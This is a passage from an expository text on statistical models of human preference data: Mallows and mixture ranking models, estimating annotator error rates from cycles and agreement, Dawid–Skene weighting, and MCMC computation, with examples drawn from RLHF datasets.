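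Overlap also matters for finding out what different groups prefer. Mao and Wu discuss a population in which half the people have one ranking and half have its exact reverse. If each person answers only one question, every pair splits 50–50, just as if everyone were tossing coins. Asking each person two questions reveals the two groups. If the rankings are A, B, C, D and D, C, B, A and nobody makes mistakes, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers C to D, and everyone who prefers B to A also prefers D to C. With an error rate of 10%, a person's two answers still fit this pattern 82% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses.

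Mao and Wu prove that recovering a mixture of k rankings generally requires groups of ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 1 comparisons from the same person, where the brackets mean rounding down. That is two comparisons for two or three rankings and three for four to seven. Smaller groups can fail even with an unlimited number of people. The theorem assumes that people report their rankings without mistakes and that the researcher can choose each question based on earlier results, so it gives a minimum rather than a recommended number.

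Many datasets for AI training and evaluation come close to this minimum or fall below it. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) cites an early dataset from LM Arena, a website where users vote on pairs of chatbot answers. It contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per user on average. A user's three votes can form a cycle only if they all concern the same three items.

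Aiyer and Shao want to rank chatbots by their average score across users, in a model where each user has her own Bradley–Terry scores. Single votes can give the wrong order because they carry little information about how strong a preference is. Suppose 70% of users score chatbot A one point higher than B, and 30% score B four points higher than A. A wins 52% of the votes, although B's average score is half a point higher. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeated comparisons needed from each user on the same task grows with log(1/g), where g is the smallest difference between two chatbots' average scores. A hidden ranking has no strengths to average, so this problem doesn't arise in the ranking model, but both models need more than one answer per person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly concludes that when people differ, it is impossible to learn their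 average reward from anonymous preferences.

### Choosing a distance

The error layer always counts contradicted answers, but the Mallows layer can measure distance from the group ranking in different ways. *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues, 2014) considers the Kendall, footrule and Spearman distances. The Spearman distance squares the number of places each item has moved and adds up the results. The next table shows all three distances from the ranking A, B, C, D, E for some rankings of the same five items.

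| Ranking | Kendall | Footrule | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, D, C, E | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C, B, A, E, D | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| B, C, D, E, A | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| E, B, C, D, A | 7 | 8 | 32 |

The second and third rankings have the same Kendall distance, but the third has twice the Spearman distance because it moves A from first place to last. The footrule distance is the same for the third and fourth rankings. Researchers have a reason to prefer the Spearman distance if they think people in the same group might swap several pairs of neighbouring items but would rarely move a favourite to the bottom.

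The choice of distance can change the group ranking. Suppose three people have the ranking A, B, C and two have B, C, A. The best-fitting group ranking is A, B, C under both the Kendall distance and the footrule. It is B, A, C under the Spearman distance, because B has the best average position, 1.6 against 1.8 for A. *Efficient and accurate inference for mixtures of Mallows models with Spearman distance* (2022) notes that the best-fitting group ranking under the Spearman distance is always the order of the average ranks, and that the other distances have no such shortcut. *MSmix* (2024), which describes software for the same model, identifies this order as the Borda ranking, named after the eighteenth-century voting method. The shortcut requires each person's ranking, which is not observed when the data are pairwise comparisons.

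All three distances are right-invariant, which means that relabelling the items doesn't change them, so Z(α) is the same for every group ranking. But only the Kendall distance has a simple formula for Z(α), and Vitelli and colleagues give this as the reason most earlier work used it. They see no reason to expect the other two distances to be less useful.

Values of α are not comparable across distances. For three items and α = 1, the probability that a member has exactly the group's ranking is 49% with the Kendall distance, 75% with the footrule and 78% with the Spearman distance. Since α controls how strongly the model penalizes departures from the group's ranking, the same value also gives the member's own answers a different relative weight under each distance. In simulations with ten items, Crispino and colleagues often set α to 3. With the footrule and their division of α by the number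 of items, each place an item moves away from its position in the group's ranking then lowers the natural log-probability by 0.3. At an error rate of 10%, an answer that contradicts the member's own ranking lowers it by as much as about seven places of movement.

In long lists, dividing α by the number of items, n, has a similar effect to using the normalised Mallows model, which Boehmer and colleagues favour. They point out that adding an item to the ordinary model is like adding one at the bottom of the group ranking, with the order of the rest unaffected. The normalised model fixes the expected distance from ρ as a share of the distance that random rankings would have. Adding an item to it is more like adding one of random quality, and it matched the real data they examined better. In long lists, it makes 1 − φ shrink in proportion to 1/n. Dividing α by n does the same, because exp(−α/n)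 is approximately 1 − α/n.

### More than one group ranking

A single group ranking is a poor description of a population with two opposed camps. The model would have to place ρ somewhere between them and choose a low α, and it would then provide little help with anyone's answers. The mixture version allows several groups, each with its own ranking ρ_c and precision α_c. If τ_c is the share of the population in group c, the probability that an annotator has the ranking r becomes

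P(r) = Σ_c τ_c exp(−α_c d(r, ρ_c)) / Z(α_c)

The rest of the likelihood stays the same, with one error rate for everybody. The model isn't given group memberships, so it infers each person's group from her answers and the group rankings.

Suppose the annotator with the cycle comes from a population with two equally large groups, one with the ranking A, B, C and the other with C, B, A, both with α = 1. Her answers raise the probability that she belongs to the first group only slightly, from 50% to 59%. The posterior probability that her own ranking is A, B, C is now 46%, down from 74% with a single group. The other two rankings that contradict only one of her answers rise from 10% to 22% each. It is therefore much less clear which of her answers was the mistake. Further answers would provide direct information about her ranking and also make it clearer which group she belongs to.

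Mixtures also require more people. Mao and Wu consider groups of equal size with a common dispersion φ close to 1, where personal rankings are almost random. Even when every person supplies a complete ranking, the number of people needed grows as 1/(1−φ)² for one group but as 1/(1−φ)⁴ for two or three. Halving 1 − φ therefore multiplies the required sample by 4 for one group and by 16 for two or three.

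The number of groups is also unknown. Crispino and colleagues fitted the model with one to seven groups and looked for an "elbow", the point after which adding groups reduces the distances within groups only slowly. They chose three groups for their listeners. Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli (2026) write in *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* that this method is often inconclusive because the distances fall steadily and several numbers of groups look equally suitable.

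Their alternative infers the number of groups along with everything else. The algorithm repeatedly takes one person out of her group and reassigns her. When her complete ranking is known, her probability of joining an existing group is proportional to the number of people in it times the Mallows probability of her ranking in that group. Her probability of starting a new group is proportional to ψ/n!, where n is the number of items and a larger ψ makes new groups more likely. With five items, 1/n! is 1/120, the probability of her ranking if all rankings were equally likely. A person therefore tends to start a new group only if she fits the existing ones badly.

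These mixtures assign each person to one group and give her one ranking. *Learning Mixed Membership Mallows Models from Pairwise Comparisons* (Ding, Ishwar and Saligrama, 2015) lets one person hold several rankings. An annotator might judge some pairs of films by their plots and others by their acting, so her answers could form a cycle even though each one correctly reports a ranking she holds. Crispino and colleagues describe this model as close to their own because both assume hidden rankings, but they object that it relies on a separability assumption that would be hard to justify for data like theirs.

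## Estimating the error rate and testing whether it is constant

The examples so far assumed an error rate, usually 10%, but in practice a researcher has to estimate it from the answers. She can count how often annotators contradict their estimated rankings, themselves, or each other. The simple formulas for all three assume that mistakes are independent and equally likely on every pair. The formula for comparing annotators with each other also assumes that they have the same preferences.

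### Counting violations

Crispino and colleagues estimate ε together with the rankings. Their prior is a truncated Beta distribution:

P(ε) ∝ ε^(κ₁−1) (1−ε)^(κ₂−1), for 0 ≤ ε < ½

For the sounds, κ₁ and κ₂ are both set to 1, which makes every error rate below one half equally probable. If the personal rankings were known, updating this prior would only require adding the number of answers that violate them to κ₁ and the number that agree with them to κ₂. The prior therefore has the same effect as a few extra answers.

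*Bayesian Preference Learning with the Mallows Rank Model* (Sorensen, Leoncio and colleagues, 2024) documents software for this model and includes an artificial dataset. The dataset was made by taking all 190 pairs from each of twelve people's rankings of 20 potatoes by weight, then reversing each answer with probability 10%. The software's default prior has κ₁ = 1 and κ₂ = 3. If exactly 228 of the 2,280 answers are violations, adding them to κ₁ and the other 2,052 answers to κ₂ gives 229 and 2,055. The estimated error rate is then 10.0%, with a 95% interval from 8.8% to 11.3%. For a single annotator with three violations in 30 answers, the same prior gives an estimate of 11.8%, with an interval from 3% to 24%.

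The rankings are not observed, so the algorithm alternates between two steps. It draws rankings given the current error rate, then draws a new error rate based on how many answers contradict those rankings, and averages over many rounds. Using only the best-fitting rankings would underestimate the error rate, because they fit some of the errors too. For example, an annotator who compares every pair among three items with an error rate of 10% makes 0.3 mistakes on average. But 91% of the time some ranking satisfies all her answers, and otherwise the best ranking contradicts only one. Counting these contradictions would give an average estimate of 3%.

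Averaging over rankings corrects for this, provided the Mallows layer describes the population well. If the layer pulls the estimated ranking of an annotator with unusual tastes too far towards the group's, some of her real preferences will count as mistakes.

### Counting cycles

Cycles provide an estimate that doesn't depend on the group ranking. When annotators have compared all three pairs in a triple, the expected share of cycles is c = ε(1−ε), so

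ε = (1 − √(1 − 4c)) / 2

Cycle rates of 1%, 9% and 16% imply error rates of 1%, 10% and 20%. Under this model the true cycle rate cannot exceed 25%, so an observed rate clearly above that would mean that something other than independent mistakes produces the cycles. The estimate needs a fair amount of data. If 200 unrelated triples contain 18 cycles, the error rate is probably between 5% and 15%.

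In the sound experiment, nine of the 46 listeners never contradicted themselves, and each listener compared about 20 complete triples. If the triples were independent, a cycle rate of 8% would produce that many consistent listeners, which implies an error rate of roughly 9%. The triples share pairs, which biases this estimate downward, but listeners can also contradict themselves in longer cycles, which biases it upward.

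Cycles are less informative if people mostly confuse similar items. Suppose an annotator with the ranking A, B, C reverses A–B and B–C 20% of the time each, but A–C only 5% of the time. Her average error rate is 15%. She produces a cycle 7% of the time, for which the formula gives an error rate of 7.6%. This estimate is too low because most of her mistakes swap two neighbours, which leaves a consistent ranking.

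Many datasets for AI training don't contain the necessary triples. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a collection of more than 233,000 comparisons in which each annotator picks the best of four responses. Each pick implies that the annotator prefers the chosen response to each of the other three, and these three preferences cannot form a cycle.

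### Comparing annotators with each other

Two annotators with the same preference about a pair disagree with probability 2ε(1−ε), so their agreement rate is a = 1 − 2ε(1−ε). Solving for the error rate gives

ε = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 73%, for example, implies an error rate of 16%.

But people may also disagree because they want different things. Suppose 90% of the population prefers A to B, 10% prefers B to A, and everyone answers wrongly 5% of the time. Two people then agree 75.9% of the time, and the formula returns 14%, nearly three times the true error rate. This 14% is the probability that an answer goes against the majority preference, whether by mistake or because the person belongs to the minority.

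The same formula also works when one person answers the same question twice, provided her preference hasn't changed and she doesn't remember her first answer. Measuring both kinds of agreement on the same pairs would separate mistakes from differences in taste. If annotators agreed with themselves 82% of the time and with each other 70% of the time, the error rate would be 10% and about 90% of people would share the majority preference on a typical pair.

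### Measured agreement

The agreement rates that people still quote come from two early OpenAI projects. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reported that researchers comparing summaries agreed with each other 73% of the time. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reported that the annotators who produced the training data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, whose answers were not used for training, agreed 77.3% of the time.

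Agreement can be much lower when the question is more subjective. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56.0% of the time.

Repeated questions are rarer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to each of several questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One of the two answers was written with access to personal information about the participant. Ten participants came back three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer 68.0% of the time.

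| Comparison | Agreement | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, between researchers (2020) | 73% | 16% |
| InstructGPT, between training annotators (2022) | 72.6% | 16% |
| InstructGPT, between other annotators (2022) | 77.3% | 13% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts*, between annotators (2026) | 56.0% | 33% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, same person after three days (2026) | 68.0% | 20% |

Differences between people can inflate every estimate except the one in the last row. With 75 comparisons, that error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 31%. The 20% estimate may also be too high for outright reversals, because participants could answer that the two responses were about the same, and switching to that answer the second time would count as a change.

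The other rows probably overstate the error rate considerably. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Annotators' preferences diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref, where four annotators compared each pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, where the researchers derived preferences from annotators' scores for each response. The researchers read samples of these cases and labelled the likely causes, often more than one per case. Differences over length were a cause in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Factual errors or broken output in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or considered unimportant, were a cause in 14% and 24%, respectively.

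If only a quarter of the disagreement in the summarisation project came from mistakes, the implied error rate would fall from 16% to 3.5%. No one has measured that share for those data, but the calculation shows that an agreement rate is weak evidence about the error rate when tastes differ.

Filtering annotators' answers can hide disagreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected three to five answers per comparison on a six-grade scale, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded comparisons where even those three differed widely. Zhang and colleagues kept all the answers for two other datasets and found a kappa of only 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The datasets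 differ in other ways too, but the filter alone could raise agreement a lot. If five annotators each chose between two answers by tossing a coin, at least three would always agree, so keeping the three most similar answers would give perfect agreement.

Some datasets don't allow any such calculation. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, HH, an early public dataset from Anthropic, has one annotator per prompt and doesn't record who gave which answer. PRISM records which of its 1,500 annotators gave each answer, but also has only one annotator per prompt. Community Alignment has at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts, so it allows comparisons between people.

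### Errors that depend on how far apart the items are

As an alternative to the constant error rate, Crispino and colleagues propose a logistic model, in which mistakes become rarer as the items get further apart in the annotator's ranking:

log(P(mistake) / (1 − P(mistake))) = −β₀ − β₁ (d − 1)/(n − 2)

Here n is the number of items and d is the difference between the two items' positions in her personal ranking, so d = 1 for neighbours and n − 1 for the first and last items. β₀ sets the error rate for neighbours, and β₁ sets how quickly the error rate falls as d increases. Both are positive, which keeps every error rate below one half. When β₁ is close to zero, the error rate is almost constant.

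With twelve items, β₀ = 1.39 and β₁ = 2.51 produce these error rates:

| Places apart | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 6 | 6.7% |
| 11 | 2% |

The average over all 66 pairs is 11%, so a model that assumes a constant error rate might estimate it at about 10% and still be wrong about most pairs.

Crispino and colleagues also simulated data from the logistic model. They recovered the rankings about as well as with constant errors, and the estimates of β₁ were concentrated near zero. This suggests that the error model made little difference to the rankings in these simulations. Simulated data cannot show that people's errors are constant, and Crispino and colleagues analysed the listeners' answers only with the constant model. The estimates near zero also don't show that the method would detect a real dependence on distance, which would take simulations with a clearly positive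 β₁ and estimates that matched it.

It is difficult to detect whether the error rate depends on the distance between two items in the ranking, because under the logistic model the error rate is highest for neighbours, and reversing two neighbours is the mistake least likely to cause a contradiction. The model also measures distance by counting places in the ranking, although two neighbours may differ greatly in quality. Crispino and colleagues suggest another version in which the error rate depends on the items' features, such as how similar two sounds are in pitch and volume.

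The constant model has been more common so far mainly because it is convenient. Sørensen and colleagues left out the logistic version to keep their presentation simple, and the software that comes with the potato data offers only a constant error rate.

### Evidence from choices between gambles

Economists have studied the same question in experiments on risk. People choose between two gambles, such as $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $40, and often choose differently when they see the same pair again. Any test of a theory of choice therefore needs a theory of errors. In the "tremble" model, the probability of a mistake is the same for every pair of gambles. In the main alternative, mistakes are more likely when the person values the two gambles almost equally.

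Harless and Camerer (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, used the version with a constant error rate to reanalyse 23 datasets containing several thousand choices. Each theory of choice permits certain patterns of answers. They assumed that every person has one of the permitted patterns and departs from it with the same probability on each choice. This is the hidden-ranking model with permitted patterns in place of rankings. It let them compare the theories on fit and parsimony. Expected utility theory, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability, did well when the two gambles in a choice had the same possible outcomes and poorly when they didn't. Because the analysis assumed a constant error rate, its results don't show that the rate is constant.

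Hey and Orme (1994) took the other approach in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*. They asked 80 people to make the same 100 choices between gambles on two different days. In their model, a person chooses according to the difference in value between the two gambles plus a normally distributed error. If the true difference equals one standard deviation of the error, the person picks the worse gamble 16% of the time. This falls to 2.3% at two standard deviations and approaches 50% for gambles of nearly equal value. Hey and Orme concluded that expected utility plus this error described many participants reasonably well. About a quarter of the answers changed on repetition, which would imply an error rate of roughly 15% if the rate were constant.

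Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002) compared the explanations directly in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*. Besides trembles and noisy differences, they considered random preferences, where a person's attitude to risk itself varies from one choice to the next. Two groups of 46 people each faced 90 choices, and the best-fitting model combined random preferences with a tremble. Random preferences explain why people waver between gambles with different merits. The tremble is needed to explain why anyone would pick a gamble that is worse in every respect. Trembles also became less frequent as participants gained experience, so even this part of the error was not constant over time.

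These results favour a small constant error rate on top of a source of variation that depends on the pair. A simple version for rankings would be

P(mistake) = ω/2 + (1 − ω) p(d)

where ω is the probability that the annotator answers at random and p(d) is an error rate that falls with distance. With ω = 4%, even the easiest comparison would go wrong at least 2% of the time. Choosing between gambles is not the same as comparing sounds or chatbot answers, though, and random preferences are changes of taste rather than mistakes.

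### Evidence from feedback on language models

Feedback on language models also suggests that some pairs are harder to judge than others. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who had first called a response "much better" chose it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". The implied error rates are 15% and 29%. With so few comparisons, the gap could be due to chance, but it led the researchers to test their models only on the "much better" pairs.

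*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) provides somewhat stronger evidence from corrections of grammatical errors. Four people judged 50 pairs on which three language models had agreed and 50 on which the models had split two to one. The people reached a consensus on 62% of the first set and 38% of the second. If every pair had the same error rate and people shared the same preferences, agreement among the models would not predict agreement among the people. But differences in taste could produce the same result if some pairs divide people more than others.

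Agreement does not rise steadily with distance in every dataset. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, people agreed 58.4% of the time on pairs with small gaps, 51.5% on pairs with medium gaps and 58.3% on pairs with large gaps. The gaps were apparently measured using a language model's scores. Since people agreed so little overall, either the scores measured something other than what people found persuasive or their answers were too noisy to show a trend.

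*Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy at different quality gaps, but for a language model, Qwen3-14B, rather than a human judge. Human experts scored 1,086 pieces of creative writing from 1 to 5, and the model then judged which of two pieces was better.

| Gap in the experts' scores | Pairs | The model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 55.1% |
| 2 | 209 | 63.5% |
| 3 | 125 | 64.4% |
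| 4 | 53 | 56.2% |

Accuracy rises and then drops for the largest gap, where it should have been highest. That row has only 53 pairs, so the drop may be due to chance. The model was wrong more than a third of the time at every gap, which suggests that it often disagreed with the experts about what makes writing good. Its errors are therefore weak evidence of how people make mistakes when they compare items by their own standards.

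### Mistakes that are not independent

The order in which two responses are shown can affect which one an annotator picks. Suppose she always picks the first when she can't tell them apart. She will agree with herself every time such a pair is repeated in the same order, and so appear to make no mistakes, but she will contradict herself every time the order is reversed. Researchers therefore need to vary the order when they repeat a question. Crispino and colleagues played the two sounds in each pair in random order. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) has a language model judge each pair in both orders and averages the two scores, which is easy with a model but doubles the work for people. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average answer was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, so annotators as a group hardly favoured either position, though individuals with opposite habits could have cancelled each other out.

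Fatigue makes errors cluster in time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists it among the influences on human judgements and warns of "annotator drift", where people's answers change over a project. Suppose an annotator has an error rate of 2% in the first half of a session and 18% in the second. A model with a constant error rate would use the average, 10%, and give every answer the same weight, although the log-odds weights are 3.9 for an early answer and 1.5 for a late one. Fatigue would produce a higher rate of cycles or changed answers late in the session. In the gambling experiment, trembles declined instead, which suggests that people improved with practice.

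Annotators can also share a misconception. The textbook's example is a fluent wrong answer that people prefer because it sounds confident. Suppose such answers fool everyone on 10% of pairs, and the error rate on the rest is 10%. Annotators are then wrong 19% of the time but agree with each other 83.8% of the time, which implies an error rate of 9%. Adding annotators would only make the wrong answers look more certain on the pairs that fool everyone.

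If an annotator prefers a false response because she believes it, the hidden-ranking model places that response higher in her personal ranking. Her choice does not count as an error, because ε measures only departures from that ranking. To find misconceptions, researchers need questions with known answers or experts who can check the facts.

### An error rate for each annotator

Some annotators are more careful than others. Suppose 90% have an error rate of 5% and the other 10% answer at random. The average error rate is then 9.5%. Estimating it from agreement between people with the same preferences gives exactly this figure, but estimating it from cycles gives only 7.3%. A researcher might attribute this gap to differences in taste when a few careless annotators caused it.

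A common error rate also gives careless annotators too much influence. If two annotators who answer at random choose A and one careful annotator with a 5% error rate chooses B, a model with a common rate will favour A. A model that used each annotator's own rate would give no weight to the random answers and put the probability of B at 95%.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate such rates without knowing the right answers. Its example was a group of anaesthetists who assessed patients' fitness for surgery. The method starts with a guess at the right answers, for instance the majority view. It estimates each person's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing much. Along the way, it gives more weight to the answers of people who often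 agree with the likely answer.

The method can give each annotator two error rates, one for pairs where the first item is better and one for pairs where the second is. An annotator who makes mistakes 5% of the time in the first case and 25% in the second tends to choose the first item, and the method can correct for this. It can also use the answers of an annotator who has misread the question and always picks the worse item, as long as most of the others have understood it. But it can't correct a misconception that most annotators share, because it would treat their common answer as right. Separate rates for each annotator also don't account for some pairs being harder than others.

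The main difficulty for preferences is that Dawid and Skene assume one right answer for everybody, so a careful annotator with unusual tastes would look unreliable. In the hidden-ranking model, each annotator can have her own ranking and an error rate based on how often her answers contradict it. An unusual annotator who answers consistently then need not be dismissed as careless. Estimating these rates requires many overlapping questions, since even 30 answers leave a wide range of possible error rates. A common prior helps by pulling poorly measured rates towards the typical one.

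Researchers can't easily avoid this work by recruiting annotators with particular characteristics. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied how consistently people scored similar prompts in PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. Demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the variation in consistency between annotators. The annotators gave scores from 0 to 100 rather than comparing responses, so the results don't convert into an error rate ε.

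The less consistent half of the annotators in PluriHarms also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were only random noise around shared opinions, removing them should make the averages more precise without consistently moving them in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators this way would produce a better reward model.

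## Computing the rankings, and how well they are recovered

In the two-layer model, the likelihood of one annotator's answers is a sum over every ranking she might have. For the twelve sounds, the sum has 479,001,600 terms per listener, and it changes with the group ranking, the precision and the error rate. Crispino and colleagues avoid computing it by using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). Their algorithm starts with arbitrary values for all the unknowns. In each round, it proposes a small random change and accepts or rejects it by a rule that, in the long run, makes the algorithm visit every combination of values in proportion to its posterior probability. If a listener's personal ranking has one sound above another in 87% of the rounds, the probability that she really prefers the first is about 87%.

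### One round of the sampler

Each round updates the unknowns in four steps.

1. The algorithm proposes a new group ranking ρ by swapping two items in the current one. If the swap doesn't increase the total distance between ρ and the personal rankings, the algorithm accepts it. If the total rises by D, it accepts with probability exp(−αD/n), where n is the number of items.
2. It proposes a new precision α close to the current one, and accepts or rejects it according to how well it fits the distances between ρ and the personal rankings.
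3. It counts the answers that contradict the current personal rankings and draws a new error rate ε from the Beta distribution that this count implies. This step needs no acceptance rule, because the algorithm can draw from the right distribution directly.
4. For each annotator separately, it proposes swapping two items in her personal ranking and accepts or rejects the swap.

The fourth step is where an annotator's answers compete with the group's ranking. The logarithm of the acceptance ratio is the difference between the scores of the new and the old ranking, with α divided by n:

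log a = −(α/n) × (change in distance from ρ) + (change in violations) × log(ε/(1−ε))

The algorithm accepts the swap with probability a, or with certainty if a is greater than 1. Take the annotator from the five-item example, who preferred E to everything else and gave a cycle of answers about A, B and C. Suppose her current personal ranking is E, D, C, B, A, which contradicts one of her answers, and the algorithm proposes D, E, C, B, A, which contradicts two. Suppose also that the proposed ranking is the same as the group ranking, with α = 3, ε = 0.1 and the footrule distance. The swap reduces her distance from the group ranking from 2 to 0, which adds 3/5 × 2 = 1.2 to log a. The extra contradiction subtracts log 9, or 2.2. log a is therefore −1.0, so the algorithm accepts the swap with probability 37%. If it rejects the swap, it keeps the old ranking and counts it once more.

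The reverse swap, from D, E, C, B, A back to E, D, C, B, A, has log a = +1.0, so the algorithm always accepts it. The algorithm therefore spends 0.37 times as long in the first ranking as in the second, the ratio of their posterior probabilities given the current ρ, α and ε. If the group also placed E above D, both terms of log a would be negative for the original proposal, and the algorithm would accept it with a probability of only 3%.

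A swap of two neighbours reverses one pair, but a swap of two items l places apart reverses 2l − 1 pairs, so it can create many violations at once. The user sets a maximum for l. If the maximum is high, the algorithm rejects most proposals, and if it is low, the algorithm moves slowly. The model doesn't allow ties, so Crispino and colleagues suggest that when an annotator has no preference between two items, the algorithm can pick one with equal probability as it runs.

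### What contradictions change

Crispino and colleagues extended the method of Vitelli and colleagues. When the error rate ε is 0, that method starts from one ranking compatible with the stated preferences and makes only changes that keep it compatible. When ε is above 0, the algorithm can start from any ranking but has to search all n! of them.

The wider search can be slow to move between equally good rankings when ε is very small. Consider an annotator who reports only the three-item cycle, with no group ranking to break the tie. Three of the six possible rankings each contradict one answer, and the other three each contradict two. Any single swap turns a ranking of the first kind into one of the second, so the algorithm must pass through a worse ranking to get from one of the best to another. It accepts the step to the worse ranking with probability 1/9 at an error rate of 10%, but only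 1/99 at 1%. If the chain is too short, it may stay near one of the best rankings and make that ranking look more certain than it is.

Users therefore have to check whether a chain has run for long enough. They usually plot the sampled values over time and discard the early rounds, before the values settle. *BayesMallows* (Sørensen, Crispino and colleagues, 2020) describes an R package for this family of models. The package assumes that each person's answers are compatible unless the user switches on the error model. In the paper's example with compatible answers, 60 people compared photographs of 15 beaches. They gave 1,442 answers, which transitive closure increased to 2,921 comparisons. With an error rate above zero, the implied comparisons are no longer certain, so the algorithm can't treat them as extra answers.

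The time per round is proportional to the number of annotators. According to Crispino and colleagues, it doesn't depend on the number of items, but longer lists need more rounds. For the sounds, they ran a million rounds after discarding the first 200,000. A million rounds can cover at most 0.2% of the possible rankings for each listener, which is enough only because most rankings fit that listener's answers so badly that they have almost no probability.

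### The normalising constant

Z(α), the constant that makes the Mallows probabilities sum to 1, cancels when the algorithm compares two group rankings or two personal rankings at the same α. It doesn't cancel in the second step, where α changes. A higher α penalises rankings far from ρ more heavily, but it also reduces Z(α), which raises the probability of rankings close to ρ.

Three items and the footrule distance are enough to show the trade-off. One ranking is at distance 0 from ρ, two are at distance 2 and three are at distance 4, so

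Z(α) = 1 + 2exp(−2α/3) + 3exp(−4α/3)

Raising α from 3 to 6 lowers Z from 1.33 to 1.04. With ten annotators and the prior that Crispino and colleagues used, the algorithm always accepts this increase in α if the personal rankings are a total distance of 2 from ρ, but accepts it only 4% of the time if the total is 6.

Only the Kendall distance has a simple formula for Z(α). For the footrule and Spearman distances, grouping the rankings by distance, as in the example, makes the sum over all rankings manageable. With twelve items, the footrule takes only 37 values, so Z(α) has 37 terms instead of 479 million. The difficulty is counting the rankings at each distance. The Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists these counts for the footrule up to 50 items. For the Spearman distance, the 2020 version of the software had counts for up to 14 items, and Sørensen and colleagues later cited a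 list that goes up to 20.

For longer lists, the software estimates Z(α) from random rankings. It can do this in advance for a range of values of α, because Z(α) doesn't depend on ρ or on anyone's answers. With 50 items and the footrule, the estimates were indistinguishable from the exact values. Lists of more than about 100 items may need 100 million random rankings for a good estimate. An alternative formula, which becomes exact as the number of items grows, was visibly inaccurate at 50 items, especially for large α.

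### Adding annotators one at a time

The MCMC algorithm has to start again whenever new answers arrive. Sørensen and colleagues developed a sequential method that updates the existing results. It keeps thousands of guesses at the group ranking, precision and error rate, each with its own set of possible personal rankings. When a new annotator's answers arrive, each guess gains or loses weight according to how probable it made those answers. Once a few guesses have most of the weight, the method copies them, drops those with little weight and uses MCMC steps to make the copies differ.

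The computation depends heavily on whether ε is zero. With ε = 0, the method draws a new annotator's ranking from those that satisfy all her answers, so it has to count them. This counting problem is #P-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. More answers can make the problem either harder or easier. For example, "A over B" and "C over D" leave six possible orders of the four items, and adding "B over C" leaves only one. Sørensen and colleagues tested this on the beach photographs by adding each person's answers one at a time and timing how long it took to list all the compatible orders of the items compared so far. The average time peaked at 4.75 seconds, after 14 answers, but one person's answers took 137 seconds.

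When ε is above zero, every ranking has the same chance of being drawn, so the method skips this count and shuffles the items at random. Shuffling is quick, but most draws are useless when the list is long. A random ranking of the twelve sounds contradicts 15 of a listener's 30 answers on average. At an error rate of 10%, her answers are about 280 billion times as probable under a ranking that contradicts three of them as under one that contradicts 15.

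Sørensen and colleagues tested the method on pairwise comparisons from 200 simulated annotators, who each gave four answers about five items. The sequential method took an average of 2.0 minutes per dataset on 30 processors, while MCMC took 7.3 seconds to analyse all the answers together. The true value of α was 0.3, and the estimates averaged 0.329 for the sequential method and 0.308 for MCMC. All the answers in this test were mutually compatible, so it doesn't show how long the method takes with contradictory answers or how well it estimates the error rate.

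The comparison also puts the sequential method at a disadvantage, because that method updated its result after every annotator. Rerunning MCMC after each arrival would have taken roughly 12 minutes in total, assuming its running time grows in proportion to the number of annotators. In a separate test with rankings of ten items, the sequential method was faster than repeated MCMC when people ranked all ten or their top five. When they ranked only their top three, its running time grew faster than MCMC's as more people arrived. Someone who compares only a few pairs from a long list leaves even more of her ranking unknown. When all the data has already been collected, Sørensen and colleagues found MCMC faster in every case they tried.

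### How well the model recovers known rankings

Measuring accuracy requires knowing the true rankings, so Crispino and colleagues simulated them. They drew personal rankings from a Mallows model with the footrule distance, generated answers with a constant error rate, and fitted the same model to the answers. In the basic setting, 40 annotators each compared an average of 25 of the 45 possible pairs of ten items, with α = 3.

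For each annotator, they found the three items most likely to be her top three and checked whether all three were in her true top five. Three items picked at random would pass this test 8% of the time.

| Error rate | Annotators who passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
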